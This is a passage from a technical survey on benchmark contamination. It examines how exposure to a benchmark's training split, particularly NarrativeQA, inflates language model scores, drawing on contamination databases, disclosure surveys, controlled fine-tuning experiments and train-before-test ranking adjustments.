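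Repeating the search with the training questions as queries would fix the first half of the problem. The second half is harder to fix. A model that has memorised some test items should score higher on those than on the clean ones, so comparing the two scores can reveal memorisation. But learning the style of the answers from a training split could help equally on every test item, which would raise both scores together, and the comparison wouldn't detect it.

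FLAN's cluster rule applied only to the instruction data, and its overlap analysis checked the pretraining corpus only for test items. Neither would have caught a copy of SQuAD's training split in the pretraining text.

The term "zero-shot" gives no extra assurance that a model wasn't trained on a benchmark's training split. Brown and colleagues used it in the looser sense of a prompt without worked examples, and explicitly left open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises patterns from its training. Wei and colleagues learned by email that GPT-3's "zero-shot" prompts for DROP and SQuAD 2.0 did include worked examples, taken from the same passage as the test question, and they marked those scores as not directly comparable with their own.

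### A database that records the split

For a 2024 workshop, Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues invited researchers to submit evidence to a public Data Contamination Database, described in *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024). Each entry names a corpus or model and an evaluation dataset, and gives the percentage of the dataset's training, development and test splits found in that corpus or model. Contributors also had to say how they detected the contamination. Some had searched training data for matching text, while others had inferred contamination from a model's behaviour.

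By June 2024 the database held 566 entries from 23 contributors. It included 432 contamination events, meaning reports of contamination above 0%. Of these, 317 concerned test splits, 95 development splits and only 20 training splits.

The database undercounts the training splits that get into training data. FLAN's appendix lists about 60 in a single mixture, three times the database's total. Contributors probably reported mostly what existing studies had looked for, which was test items. The workshop also defined contamination as evaluation data in pretraining corpora, so contributors had little reason to report a training split in an instruction collection.

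The database is still useful for finding corpora that need a closer look. It records RACE's development or test items in C4, OSCAR and RedPajama v2, three large collections of web text. It also lists xP3, a collection of prompts built from existing datasets, because xP3 included validation data from the translation benchmark FLORES as training data. None of the pretraining corpora in the report has an entry for NarrativeQA's development or test split, but this is weak evidence that they don't contain it, since an entry exists only if somebody has looked and submitted the result.

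Positive entries may also reflect only exposure to the source text. DROP and SQuAD 2.0 are listed as contaminated for GPT-3, although the overlap was almost entirely in the passages. Sainz and colleagues acknowledge that entries are hardly comparable because the evidence comes from such different methods, and they link each entry to its source so that users can judge for themselves.

### Reporting rules and open training data

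Zhang and colleagues argue that because developers choose which benchmark results to publish, they should also publish overlap statistics for those benchmarks or release their training data. Statisticians are similarly expected to give confidence intervals with their estimates.

One survey of whether developers report overlap between training and test data covered a flagship model from each of 30 developers, limited to models with results published before September 2024. The researchers searched each developer's papers and web pages for terms such as "contamination" and "overlap", and gave developers who scored zero a chance to respond. Nine models passed, four of them because their training data was open: Pythia, OLMo, RedPajama-INCITE 7B and StarCoder 2. OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Writer passed because they had published an analysis of overlap, and Apple because it had described how it filtered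 benchmark data out before training. Of the 21 models that failed, Gemini 1.5 Pro did so because Google had given too little detail about its method. The rest, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek's model, had no analysis.

The count of nine models out of 30 overstates disclosure about training splits. Zhang and colleagues define overlap as the extent to which test data appears in the training data. A developer could train on every question in NarrativeQA's training split and truthfully report zero overlap, because its training and test splits share no stories. The five models that passed without open data therefore met a standard that does not cover the use of training splits. Developers could close this gap by stating, for each benchmark they report, whether any stage of training used its training split or data derived from it. OpenAI's statement about GSM8K shows that a company can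 disclose this without releasing any data.

An outsider can settle the question directly only for the four models with open data, by searching that data for the training questions. Sometimes an older model will also work. *Super-NaturalInstructions* built its largest model from T5 1.1, which Google had pretrained on C4 alone. C4 is public, so a researcher could search it for NarrativeQA's training split and, if nothing turned up, treat T5 1.1 as an unexposed base model for that dataset. T5 1.1 would be a poor choice for RACE, because the database lists some of RACE's evaluation items as present in C4. UnifiedQA and Flan-T5 are also based on T5, but they would need separate checks because their developers added labelled datasets afterwards.

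## Controlled experiments that add a training split on purpose

Documents can show that a developer used a training split, but not how many points it added to the model's score. To measure that, researchers train one copy of a model with the split and another without it, then compare their scores. A few groups have done this for reading comprehension. Most of their models are small, and even the 2026 experiments described here use models of at most 9 billion parameters, so the effects may be larger or smaller in the largest systems.

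### Many training splits at once

Zhou and colleagues continued training four models on the training splits of all the benchmarks they planned to test them on. They trained a second version of each model only on MMLU's auxiliary training set, a collection of multiple-choice questions from other datasets. They trained a third version on all the splits plus the test prompts, meaning the instructions and worked examples used in the evaluation. They did not train any of these versions on the test questions.

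The table gives scores on three reading tests. RACE-middle, the easier part of RACE, has four-option exam questions. In CoQA, the model writes short answers to questions in a conversation about a passage. C3 is a multiple-choice test in Chinese.

| Test | Model | Original | MMLU's training set only | All training splits | All splits and test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-middle | GPT-Neo 1.3B | 36.2 | 35.9 | 49.5 | 51.9 |
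| | phi-1.5 1.3B | 41.7 | 48.1 | 54.4 | 55.8 |
| | OpenLLaMA 3B | 44.8 | 41.4 | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| | LLaMA-2 7B | 28.5 | 34.3 | 61.9 | 58.8 |
| CoQA | GPT-Neo 1.3B | 30.4 | 0.2 | 33.7 | 13.9 |
| | phi-1.5 1.3B | 31.6 | 10.9 | 7.3 | 8.3 |
| | OpenLLaMA 3B | 55.0 | 0.6 | 54.7 | 60.7 |
| | LLaMA-2 7B | 25.9 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 63.8 |
| C3 | GPT-Neo 1.3B | 24.2 | 40.5 | 48.6 | 47.6 |
| | phi-1.5 1.3B | 25.0 | 42.9 | 53.4 | 53.2 |
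| | OpenLLaMA 3B | 24.8 | 49.4 | 54.0 | 52.7 |
| | LLaMA-2 7B | 37.7 | 78.1 | 78.3 | 78.6 |

On RACE-middle, three of the four models gained 12 or 13 points from the training splits. LLaMA-2 gained 33, but it started close to the chance score of 25 and well below a model less than half its size. That score presumably understated its reading ability, so part of its gain probably came from learning how to respond to the questions. Phi-1.5 ended slightly above the 53.0 of an ordinary LLaMA-65B, which has fifty times as many parameters.

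The C3 results show how much practice with a format can raise scores. LLaMA-2's score rose from 37.7 to 78.1 after training on MMLU's training set, whose sources, such as ARC and RACE, are in English. Adding all the other splits, including C3's own, raised it only to 78.3. For the other three models, MMLU's set alone produced between 63% and 84% of the full gain. Most of the rise therefore didn't require C3's split, although Zhou and colleagues cite the doubled C3 scores as a reason to keep training splits out of pretraining.

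MMLU's training set includes RACE data, but training on it raised the RACE-middle score for only two of the four models and the score on the harder RACE-high for only one. Training on a dataset's questions may do little to raise a model's score if the evaluation formats its questions differently.

CoQA scores fell sharply after training on MMLU's training set alone. No model scored above 11, probably because the models had learned to choose an option, while CoQA requires an answer of a few words. Training on all the splits, including CoQA's, fixed this for three models but left phi-1.5 at 7.3, so a model can score badly even on a dataset it was trained on. A lack of information can't explain phi-1.5's result. When Zhou and colleagues also trained on the test items themselves, phi-1.5 scored 5.0 on CoQA and LLaMA-2 scored 81.5. More likely, phi-1.5 no longer wrote answers in a form that the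 scoring could credit. Its small size doesn't explain this, since GPT-Neo is just as small and gained slightly from the splits.

Adding the test prompts changed RACE-middle scores by between −3 and +2.5 points, but raised GSM8K scores by 4 to 9 points for every model. On GSM8K, models are prompted to write out their reasoning, so they can learn more from the worked examples.

These runs probably exaggerate what happens in practice, because the models trained on the benchmark data last and without other text to dilute it. The scores also have no error bars, and no comparison run used the same amount of training on unrelated data. *Benchmark Shadows* (2026) describes a more careful design that fixes the model, the optimiser and the amount of training. It also includes a run in which only the learning-rate schedule changes, to separate the schedule's effects from those of the data.

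An experiment at the Chinese video company Bilibili is closer to what developers do. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining a 1.9-billion-parameter model twice from the same checkpoint, once on natural text and once with 7% instruction data mixed in. The instruction data raised MMLU from 43.8 to 51.2, ARC-Challenge from 42.8 to 59.6 and GSM8K from 12.8 to 28.9, but lowered HellaSwag from 63.2 to 57.8. Of the two models the company released, however, the one trained with instruction data scored 18 points higher on HellaSwag, so even the direction of an effect can change between runs. Li and colleagues don't name the datasets in their instruction data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gain came from benchmark training splits.

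### NarrativeQA with and without its own training split

Khashabi and colleagues measured what a single training split contributes to UnifiedQA by retraining the 11-billion-parameter model several times, leaving out one training dataset each time. Experiments that add many datasets together can't separate the effect of one split from the others. The table shows how the model did on some of the datasets with and without their own training splits.

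| Dataset | With its own split | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA (ROUGE-L) | 65.2 | 52.5 |
| RACE (accuracy) | 87.3 | 78.5 |
| OpenBookQA (accuracy) | 86.0 | 77.8 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 89.6 | 47.3 |
| BoolQ (accuracy) | 90.2 | 8.3 |
| MCTest (accuracy) | 95.0 | 95.6 |

Guessing would get about half of BoolQ's yes-or-no questions right, so a score of 8.3 means the model mostly wasn't answering yes or no. SQuAD 2.0 is similar. It was the only training set with questions that the passage can't answer, so without it the model had no examples of declining to answer. The MCTest score didn't drop, presumably because the model had already learned from RACE to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage. A training split seems to matter most when it is the only source of something the test requires.

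Leaving out NarrativeQA's training split lowered UnifiedQA's score on NarrativeQA by 12.7 points, and the test split is large enough that sampling error is under one point. This is the most direct measurement of training-split exposure on NarrativeQA. It probably understates the effect for a model with no question-answering training, because UnifiedQA was still trained on all its other datasets. In a pilot study, Khashabi and colleagues trained T5-small on NarrativeQA alone, and it scored 51.5. The 11-billion-parameter UnifiedQA trained without NarrativeQA's split scored only a point higher.

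A label-free method applied to UnifiedQA and measured on NarrativeQA therefore starts about 13 points higher than it would from the same model trained without NarrativeQA's training split. The comparison covers only the setting in which the model reads plot summaries, and it uses a single run per dataset, so it doesn't show how much the scores would vary across repeated training runs.

### How much of the gain needs the test items

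Exposure to a training split can appear to help a model almost as much as exposure to the test itself. Palavalli and colleagues compared the two using SQuAD and the Children's Book Test, a multiple-choice test on excerpts from children's books. They split each dataset equally into training, test and spare items. The baseline was GPT-2 Large, fine-tuned on the training items. In the other runs, they first continued pretraining the model on either the spare items or the test items, mixed with 10,000 samples of web text, and then fine-tuned it on the training items.

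On SQuAD, exact match was 41.8 for the baseline, 52.4 after training on the spare items and about 53.5 after training on the test items. About 90% of the gain was therefore possible without training on test items, and the remaining difference of about one point is close to the standard deviation across three runs. On the Children's Book Test, the corresponding scores were 19.4, 44.2 and 52.1, so 76% of the gain was possible without training on test items.

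That 76% is less certain than the SQuAD figure. In another pair of runs, Palavalli and colleagues had GPT-3.5 add text to the passages. The spare items then gave 50.5 and the test items 49.1, so the test items had no advantage.

The answers didn't have to be the human ones either. When Palavalli and colleagues replaced the answers to the spare items with ones that GPT-3.5 had written, GPT-2 scored 50.6 on SQuAD and 49.0 on the Children's Book Test. On SQuAD this kept 83% of the gain from the original spare items, and on the Children's Book Test it did better than the original answers. A developer who keeps a dataset's questions and regenerates the answers may therefore get most of the benefit of the training split without using a single human label directly. (GPT-3.5 may well have learned from such labels itself.)

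These figures measure the effect of adding a second set of labelled data to a baseline that had already trained on one. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-2's exact match on SQuAD was about 1. The training items raised it by about 40 points, and the spare items raised it by another 11. The spare items were new to the model. A second round of training on the same split, as happens when a supervised baseline starts from a model already exposed to that split, would probably have added less.

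Palavalli and colleagues tested one model, GPT-2, whose original pretraining data is not public. They also placed the extra items at the end of pretraining, where the model would retain them best. Larger models memorise more, so a larger model might gain more than GPT-2 did from having seen the test items. In that case, a smaller share of the gain would be achievable without seeing any test items.

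### Training on half of a benchmark and testing on the other half

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) used a newer model with open training data, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct. They split three benchmarks in half at random, fine-tuned the model on one half (the "seen" items) and tested it on both. The seen half acts as a training split and the unseen half as a test split.

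This experiment uses only one of MuSR's three task types, murder mysteries with two suspects. ZebraLogic consists of logic-grid puzzles, and MBPP of short programming tasks. For each benchmark, Spiesberger and colleagues trained some versions of the model on exact copies of the seen items and others on "semantic duplicates", which pose the same underlying problem in a different form. They also tested every version on a control benchmark from a related field. If training improved reasoning in general, the control score should rise too.

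| Training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR** | | | TrueDetective |
| None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| Same logic, new story | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| **ZebraLogic** | | | ARC-Challenge |
| None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| Clues shuffled, categories replaced, text paraphrased | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
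| **MBPP** | | | HumanEval |
| None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| New solutions in Python | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, the model gained 21 points on mysteries it had never seen, as much as on those it had trained on. MuSR generates its mysteries from logic trees with branches such as means, motive and opportunity, so 125 examples may be enough to learn how the puzzles work. On ZebraLogic, training on exact copies raised the score on the unseen half by 6.5 points, and training on the most heavily altered puzzles lowered it by 8.5. On MBPP, training on exact copies added 2.4 points and training on new solutions added 7.2, but each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so neither gain is clearly different from zero.

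The benefit of a training split therefore depends heavily on the benchmark. Some of the benefit may come from the teacher model, Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote the step-by-step answers that Olmo trained on. Spiesberger and colleagues found that a better teacher gave larger gains on MuSR.

The paper calls gains "shallow" when they reach the unseen half but not the control, and its controls are too weak to establish this. Olmo scores 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the test may be too hard to show an improvement. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic grids. HumanEval is the best-matched control because it also consists of programming tasks, and the score on it rose by 12 points after training on the new MBPP solutions.

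They also trained Olmo on the items in its own data that were most similar to each benchmark without being duplicates. This hardly changed the MuSR and MBPP scores and lowered the ZebraLogic score to 22.9. This comparison is also weak for MuSR, because they found nothing resembling a MuSR problem in the data they searched, so the "most similar" items were not very similar.

#### A lower dose

To approximate realistic conditions, Spiesberger and colleagues estimated from MBPP that each test item has about 4 semantic duplicates per 10,000 training examples. They then fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 ordinary instruction examples, with 500 replaced by semantic duplicates of the 125 seen MuSR items, four per item. After ten passes over the data, the models trained with duplicates outscored those trained without them on the unseen half by 11.4 points for Olmo 3 7B, 9.9 for Qwen3 8B and 11.4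 for Qwen3.5 9B.

The Olmo result is the least convincing. After five passes there was no difference on the unseen half, and the later gap is partly due to the score of the model without duplicates falling from 57.4 to 51.0. Exact copies gave Olmo no advantage on unseen items, although they helped both Qwen models about as much as semantic duplicates did.

The rate is natural for a single item, but duplicating all 125 items made MuSR 5% of the training data. That share seems high for simulating accidental test leakage, but it is quite modest for simulating training-split exposure, since UnifiedQA drew about one in eight of its training examples from NarrativeQA.

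#### Duplicates in Olmo 3's own data

The search of Olmo 3's data showed that its reinforcement-learning stage included exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark on which Olmo's developers had reported results. The developers have since corrected the error. Accuracy on ZebraLogic rose from 28.4 to 32.9 during that stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues think this was probably because the model trained directly on the test puzzles. Many of the puzzles they treated as "unseen" in their own experiment were therefore already in the model's training data.

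They also found semantic duplicates for every MBPP problem and for 76% of problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site. The best standard filter they tried would have removed only 6.5% of the duplicate pairs. Many MBPP problems are common exercises, such as flattening a nested list, that anyone collecting code would pick up, so not all of these duplicates are leakage in the ordinary sense. Still, searching for exact wording is not enough to show that a base model wasn't exposed to a benchmark, even when all of its training data is open.

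### What a model learns from a training split

A model trained on a benchmark's training split can score higher on the test split because it has learned near-copies of the test questions, the subject matter, the question writers' habits, or the form of the answers. How the dataset's creators divided the data partly determines which of these the model can learn.

#### Near-copies across splits

Splitting a dataset at random by question often leaves near-copies of test questions in the training split. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) examined three such datasets, Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. They asked annotators to check 1,000 test questions from each, and 28% to 34% had a paraphrase with the same answer in the training split. Most pairs differed by a word or two. For example, two questions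 asked who played Pink in *The Wall*, but only one mentioned Pink Floyd. Between 58% and 72% of test answers were also answers to training questions.

These overlaps make a large difference to scores. BART, a language model fine-tuned to answer from memory, scored 26.5 on Natural Questions overall. It scored 67.6 on questions with a paraphrase in the training split, 10.2 when only the answer appeared there, and 0.8 when neither did. A simple program that found the most similar training question and returned its answer scored 26.7, slightly better than BART. Fusion-in-Decoder, the best system that could look things up in Wikipedia, dropped less, from 71.3 on the paraphrased questions to 34.5 on those with no overlap. Part of the gap may exist because the overlapping questions are easier, since Lewis and colleagues expect frequent answers, such as countries, to be rarer among the questions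 without overlap.

For these three datasets, exposure to the training split also contaminates roughly a third of the test items. NarrativeQA largely avoids this because its test questions are about stories that aren't in the training split. Memorising the answer to "Who kills Jacob?" doesn't help with "Who kills Hamlet?", even though the questions may look alike.

#### Subject matter

NarrativeQA is divided by story, so the training split does not contain the test plots. A model that has learned those plots has usually done so from the source texts.

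Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, offer some evidence that pretraining on the source text may matter little when the passage is in the prompt. They pretrained small GPT-2 models from scratch, some with SQuAD's evaluation passages in the pretraining data and some with the questions and answers as well. The average F1 was 9.1 without either, 9.8 with the passages and 11.5 with the questions and answers too. All these scores are very low, so the experiment is weak evidence about capable models. Repeating the evaluation data raised scores only up to about ten copies. Scores then began to fall, and with twenty copies they were sometimes below those of the model trained without that data.

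#### The annotators' habits

People who write many questions tend to develop habits, and a model can learn them if the same people wrote the training and evaluation splits. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested this with BERT-base, a small language model. On OpenBookQA, which had 84 annotators, including the annotator's identity with each question raised accuracy from 52.2 to 56.4. The model could also often identify the annotator from the text alone.

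Geva and colleagues then held out all the questions written by a small group of annotators and compared accuracy on them with accuracy on a random selection of the same size. Across five groups on OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for the held-out annotators. On CommonsenseQA, it was lower for some groups and higher for others. On MNLI, a much larger dataset with 380 annotators, the differences were at most 5 points.

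Some annotators might write harder questions. To check this, Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of a prolific annotator's questions into the training data, keeping its total size constant. Accuracy on that annotator's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points on both OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so unfamiliarity with the annotator must explain a good part of the deficit on those datasets. Accuracy hardly changed on MNLI.

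Although NarrativeQA is split by story, the same crowd worker could have written questions about both a training story and a test story. A model trained on the training split would then have learned some of that worker's style. NarrativeQA is larger than OpenBookQA and much smaller than MNLI, so the effect may be somewhere between the effects on those two datasets. These results come from a single small model, so it is unclear how strongly today's much larger models depend on such habits.

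#### The form of the answers

The form of the answers is the hardest thing to keep out of a training split, because every split shares it by design. Palavalli and colleagues helped isolate its effect in one pair of runs by removing the passages from the spare items, leaving only questions and answers. A model can learn from these what answers look like, but not how to find them in a text. On the Children's Book Test, the items without passages still produced 86% of the gain from complete items. On SQuAD they produced only 27%, perhaps because the answers there are spans of the passage and the baseline had already learned to copy them.

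A model can learn more about the form of answers from NarrativeQA than from SQuAD. Most NarrativeQA answers don't appear word for word in the summary, so a model that always copies a span can't match them exactly. They also average 6.2 tokens, against 3.0 for SQuAD, by Khashabi and colleagues' count, and ROUGE-L penalises answers of the wrong length. NarrativeQA was UnifiedQA's only source of free-form answers.

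UnifiedQA lost 12.7 points when NarrativeQA's split was left out of its training. Exposure to the test plots can't explain the loss, and near-copies of test questions can't explain most of it. Much of the loss was probably due to the form of the answers, and the rest to the workers' habits and to practice at reading plot summaries. No published run separates these three factors. A small first test would be to take the model trained without the split, train it further on a few dozen NarrativeQA answers with no stories or summaries attached, and measure how much of the 12.7 points it regains.

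## Comparing released models that had unequal training on the task

Outside researchers cannot retrain a company's models with a particular dataset left out, but they can evaluate dozens of released models and look for patterns that unequal training would explain. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared older and newer models on the same benchmarks, while Li and Flanigan compared models' scores on older and newer datasets.

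### Newer and older models at the same compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues evaluated 56 pretrained models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. They included a model only if its developer had published the amount of training text and had not mentioned any fine-tuning. They used the published amounts to estimate pretraining compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

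Models trained with more compute usually score higher, so newer models were compared with older ones that had used the same compute. The dividing line was November 2023, because developers' papers from about then began to describe preparing models for benchmark tasks. For example, Stability AI rewrote some of StableLM 2's pretraining data to look more like question answering, and Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 by testing candidates on benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method, which ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and favours the closest ones. Even the top-ranked documents are only moderately similar to the examples, so a developer can prepare a model for a benchmark this way without including any of its questions.

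The regression was

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + error

where A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, c is the level of compute below which models only guess, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. It was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same data before testing it again. For MMLU they used its auxiliary training set, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. For GSM8K they used about 600,000 problems from two public mathematics collections. The gap between newer and older models shrank to half a point on each benchmark and was no longer statistically significant. Among 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, the newer models' lead also shrank, from 6.3 points to 0.1 on MMLU and from 15.4 to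 2.7 on GSM8K.

Comparisons between model families changed too. Before the extra training, Qwen 1.5 was clearly ahead of Llama 2 and Pythia at equal compute, and no Pythia model did better than chance. Afterwards, all three families followed nearly the same curve. Pythia is an obvious candidate for anyone looking for an unexposed base model because its training data are open, but its initial score is a poor guide to what it can do after a little training on the format.

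### Recreating the lead

Newer models could be better for many reasons, such as cleaner data, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran two checks on their explanation.

One experiment used only older models and fine-tuned a copy of each of the larger ones on the task data. The tuned copies led the untuned models by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' leads. A larger lead would be expected if every copy had trained on the task but only some of the newer models had. Further fine-tuning of both groups reduced the gap to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

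They also trained a classifier to distinguish newer from older models using only compute and accuracy. It was right 65% of the time on MMLU and 74% on GSM8K. After the older models were fine-tuned, it was right only 52% and 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

The other check changed the format of the questions. Evaluators usually test ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag in "cloze" form. They leave the list of options out of the prompt, measure the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the question, and count the most probable one as its answer. For MMLU, the prompt lists the options and the model has to pick one. Newer models had no significant lead on ARC-Challenge or HellaSwag in cloze form, but they led by 12.0 and 11.4 points when the same questions used MMLU's format. Putting MMLU in cloze form removed their lead there.

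This points to task training more than to memorised test items. A model that had memorised the correct answer to a question should find that answer more probable in cloze form as well, so memorisation should produce a lead in both formats. One could object that the model might have memorised the items complete with lettered options, which would help mainly in multiple choice. But fine-tuning on MMLU's auxiliary set also closed the gap on HellaSwag, and practice on other questions can't supply memorised answers to HellaSwag's test. (ARC is weaker evidence, because its training split is one of the auxiliary set's sources.)

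Results from five harder benchmarks are mixed. All the leads in the table's middle column are statistically significant. In the last column, which gives the size of each gap but not its direction, only the gaps for MMLU Pro and MATH Level 5 are significant.

| Benchmark | Newer models' lead (points) | Gap after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
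| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

GPQA and MuSR are useful because Hugging Face chose them for its leaderboard as benchmarks that models were unlikely to have seen. Access to GPQA's test set is restricted, and MuSR was new. Newer models still scored higher on both, but the lead disappeared once all the models had the same fine-tuning.

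The adjustment worked less well on MMLU Pro, perhaps because its questions have ten options and most of the fine-tuning questions had four. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues removed six wrong options from each question, the lead fell from 4.9 points to a non-significant 1.6. The fine-tuning data apparently have to match the test's format quite closely.

None of these figures estimates what a benchmark's own training split adds, because task training covers much more than that split.

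### What the causal argument assumes

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues assume that a model's date influences its compute and its task training, and that all three can influence accuracy. They rely on the saturation assumption described earlier because nobody can observe the amount of task training directly. Their comparison also requires fine-tuning after pretraining to act much like mixing task data into pretraining.

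On those assumptions, they attributed 7.1 points of the newer models' advantage on MMLU and 16.8 points on GSM8K to task training. The remaining advantage was −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). The GSM8K estimate is therefore compatible with a real advantage or disadvantage of up to about 6 points for newer models.

The main result is otherwise fairly robust. Moving the cutoff to September 2023 or January 2024 made little difference, as did choosing the best of five learning rates for only the newer models. Dividing the models by language instead of date gave a similar pattern. Models trained on both English and Chinese led those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, and equal fine-tuning removed those leads too.

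Unequal task training would explain all these results, but so would fine-tuning that pulls models of similar compute together whatever had separated them. The MMLU cloze results are evidence against the second explanation, because the newer models' lead disappeared there without any fine-tuning. There is no such check for GSM8K. A newer model may have learned more mathematics in pretraining, as well as how to answer word problems, and 600,000 practice problems could help an older model catch up on both. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues would count both as task training, but only knowing how to answer word problems is mere familiarity with the test.

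### Fine-tuning on each benchmark's own training split

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the adjustment to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned every model separately on each benchmark's training split, using up to 50,000 examples and choosing the best of three learning rates on validation data. The benchmarks include BoolQ and NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions without passages, but not NarrativeQA.

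Kendall's τ measures how well two benchmarks agree on the ranking of models. It is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. After fine-tuning, the average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so agreement rose from 76% of model pairs to about 88%. NQ-Open was an outlier before fine-tuning, and its average τ with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

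Rankings that agree more aren't necessarily more accurate, since fine-tuning might have erased real differences in specialised skills. Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence that the new rankings reflect differences the models already had. Before fine-tuning, they measured how well each model predicted ordinary text from 2025. The resulting ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning for models without instruction tuning (average τ of 0.78), but less well for instruction-tuned models (0.51).

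The choice of fine-tuning data can also affect the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned a small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Larger sets might give closer results, since training on so few examples may have stopped well short of saturation. But an evaluator choosing among public datasets can't assume that the choice won't matter. Using a benchmark's own training split avoids most of this problem if the split resembles the test. MMLU's auxiliary training set doesn't resemble its test very closely, because the set is largely reading comprehension and MMLU tests knowledge.

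Wang and Heckel propose an alternative that needs only one labelled example. They use reinforcement learning on that example to teach the model the format, then reward majority answers on the test questions, without using the correct answers. This raised the correlation between model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA from 0.58 to 0.91. The first step can be essential. Without it, a model trained on a clinical benchmark learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses.

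This alternative is poorly suited to testing claims about label-free training, because most of it is label-free training. An evaluator who used it to prepare the base model would already have applied something close to the method under study. It would also be hard to apply to NarrativeQA, where correct answers can be worded in many ways, so a majority vote needs a way to decide which answers match.

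### Applying the adjustment to NarrativeQA

For NarrativeQA in the summary setting, equal fine-tuning would go roughly as follows:

1. Select models whose weights can be fine-tuned.
2. Train each one on the training questions with their plot summaries, using the same prompt format throughout.
3. Choose the learning rate and length of training for each model on the validation split, and check that further training no longer raises the score.
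4. Evaluate every model on the test split with the same prompt and metric.

NarrativeQA's splits suit this procedure, and the main obstacles are practical. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained with a context of 600 tokens to save computation, but fine-tuning their models still took about 10,000 hours on H100 processors, compared with 400 for evaluation. An average NarrativeQA summary is longer than 600 tokens, and the full-story setting would take far more computation. Some commercial developers don't readily allow fine-tuning, so their models would have to be left out.

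The procedure gives a fair comparison of two starting models. It can't show whether a self-supervised method matches a supervised one, because it trains every model on the labels. Applying it after the self-supervised method would only show whether that method had left the model better prepared to learn from labels. Zhang and colleagues call the adjusted score a model's "potential". Zhang (2026) explains in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* that ordinary leaderboards show which model works best immediately, while adjusted rankings show which adapts best to new data. Zero-shot claims are about immediate performance, so adjusted rankings don't test them.

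For claims of parity, the adjustment is probably more useful as a way to find a comparable unexposed model. In the worked example with invented scores, supervised training took the unexposed model from 30 to 55 and the exposed one from 48 to 56. If two real models behaved like this, their similar final scores would suggest that they had similar ability and that most of the 18-point difference in their base scores came from earlier task training. A researcher could then run the self-supervised method on the unexposed model, starting from its original weights, which were not trained on the labels used to choose it, and compare the result with 55.

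### Datasets released before and after a model's training data

Li and Flanigan used release dates to look for exposure to the datasets during training. They tested 12 models, five from OpenAI's GPT-3 series and seven open ones, on 16 classification datasets released between 2009 and 2023. In 136 of the 192 combinations of model and dataset, the dataset was released before the model's training data was collected, so the model could have trained on it. In the other 56, the dataset was released afterward.

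The researchers compared each score with a majority-class baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. On BoolQ, released in 2019, the baseline is 62.2% and GPT-3.5-turbo scored 87.1% without worked examples. On CREPE, a 2023 dataset about questions with false assumptions, the baseline is 72.8% and the same model scored 69.3%. Across all combinations of model and dataset, models beat the baseline significantly more often on datasets that existed before the models' training data was collected than on newer ones, with or without worked examples in the prompt.

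A rival explanation is that newer datasets are harder. Li and Flanigan removed tasks known to be difficult for language models, including GSM8K, and found that fine-tuned models' accuracy on the rest had no relation to the datasets' release year (R² = 0.001). This is good evidence that the newer datasets are no harder to learn from labelled examples, but they could still be harder to answer from a prompt alone. Most of the older datasets are standard tests of skills such as recognising paraphrases, while one of the newer ones requires judging whether a central bank's statements are "hawkish" or "dovish".

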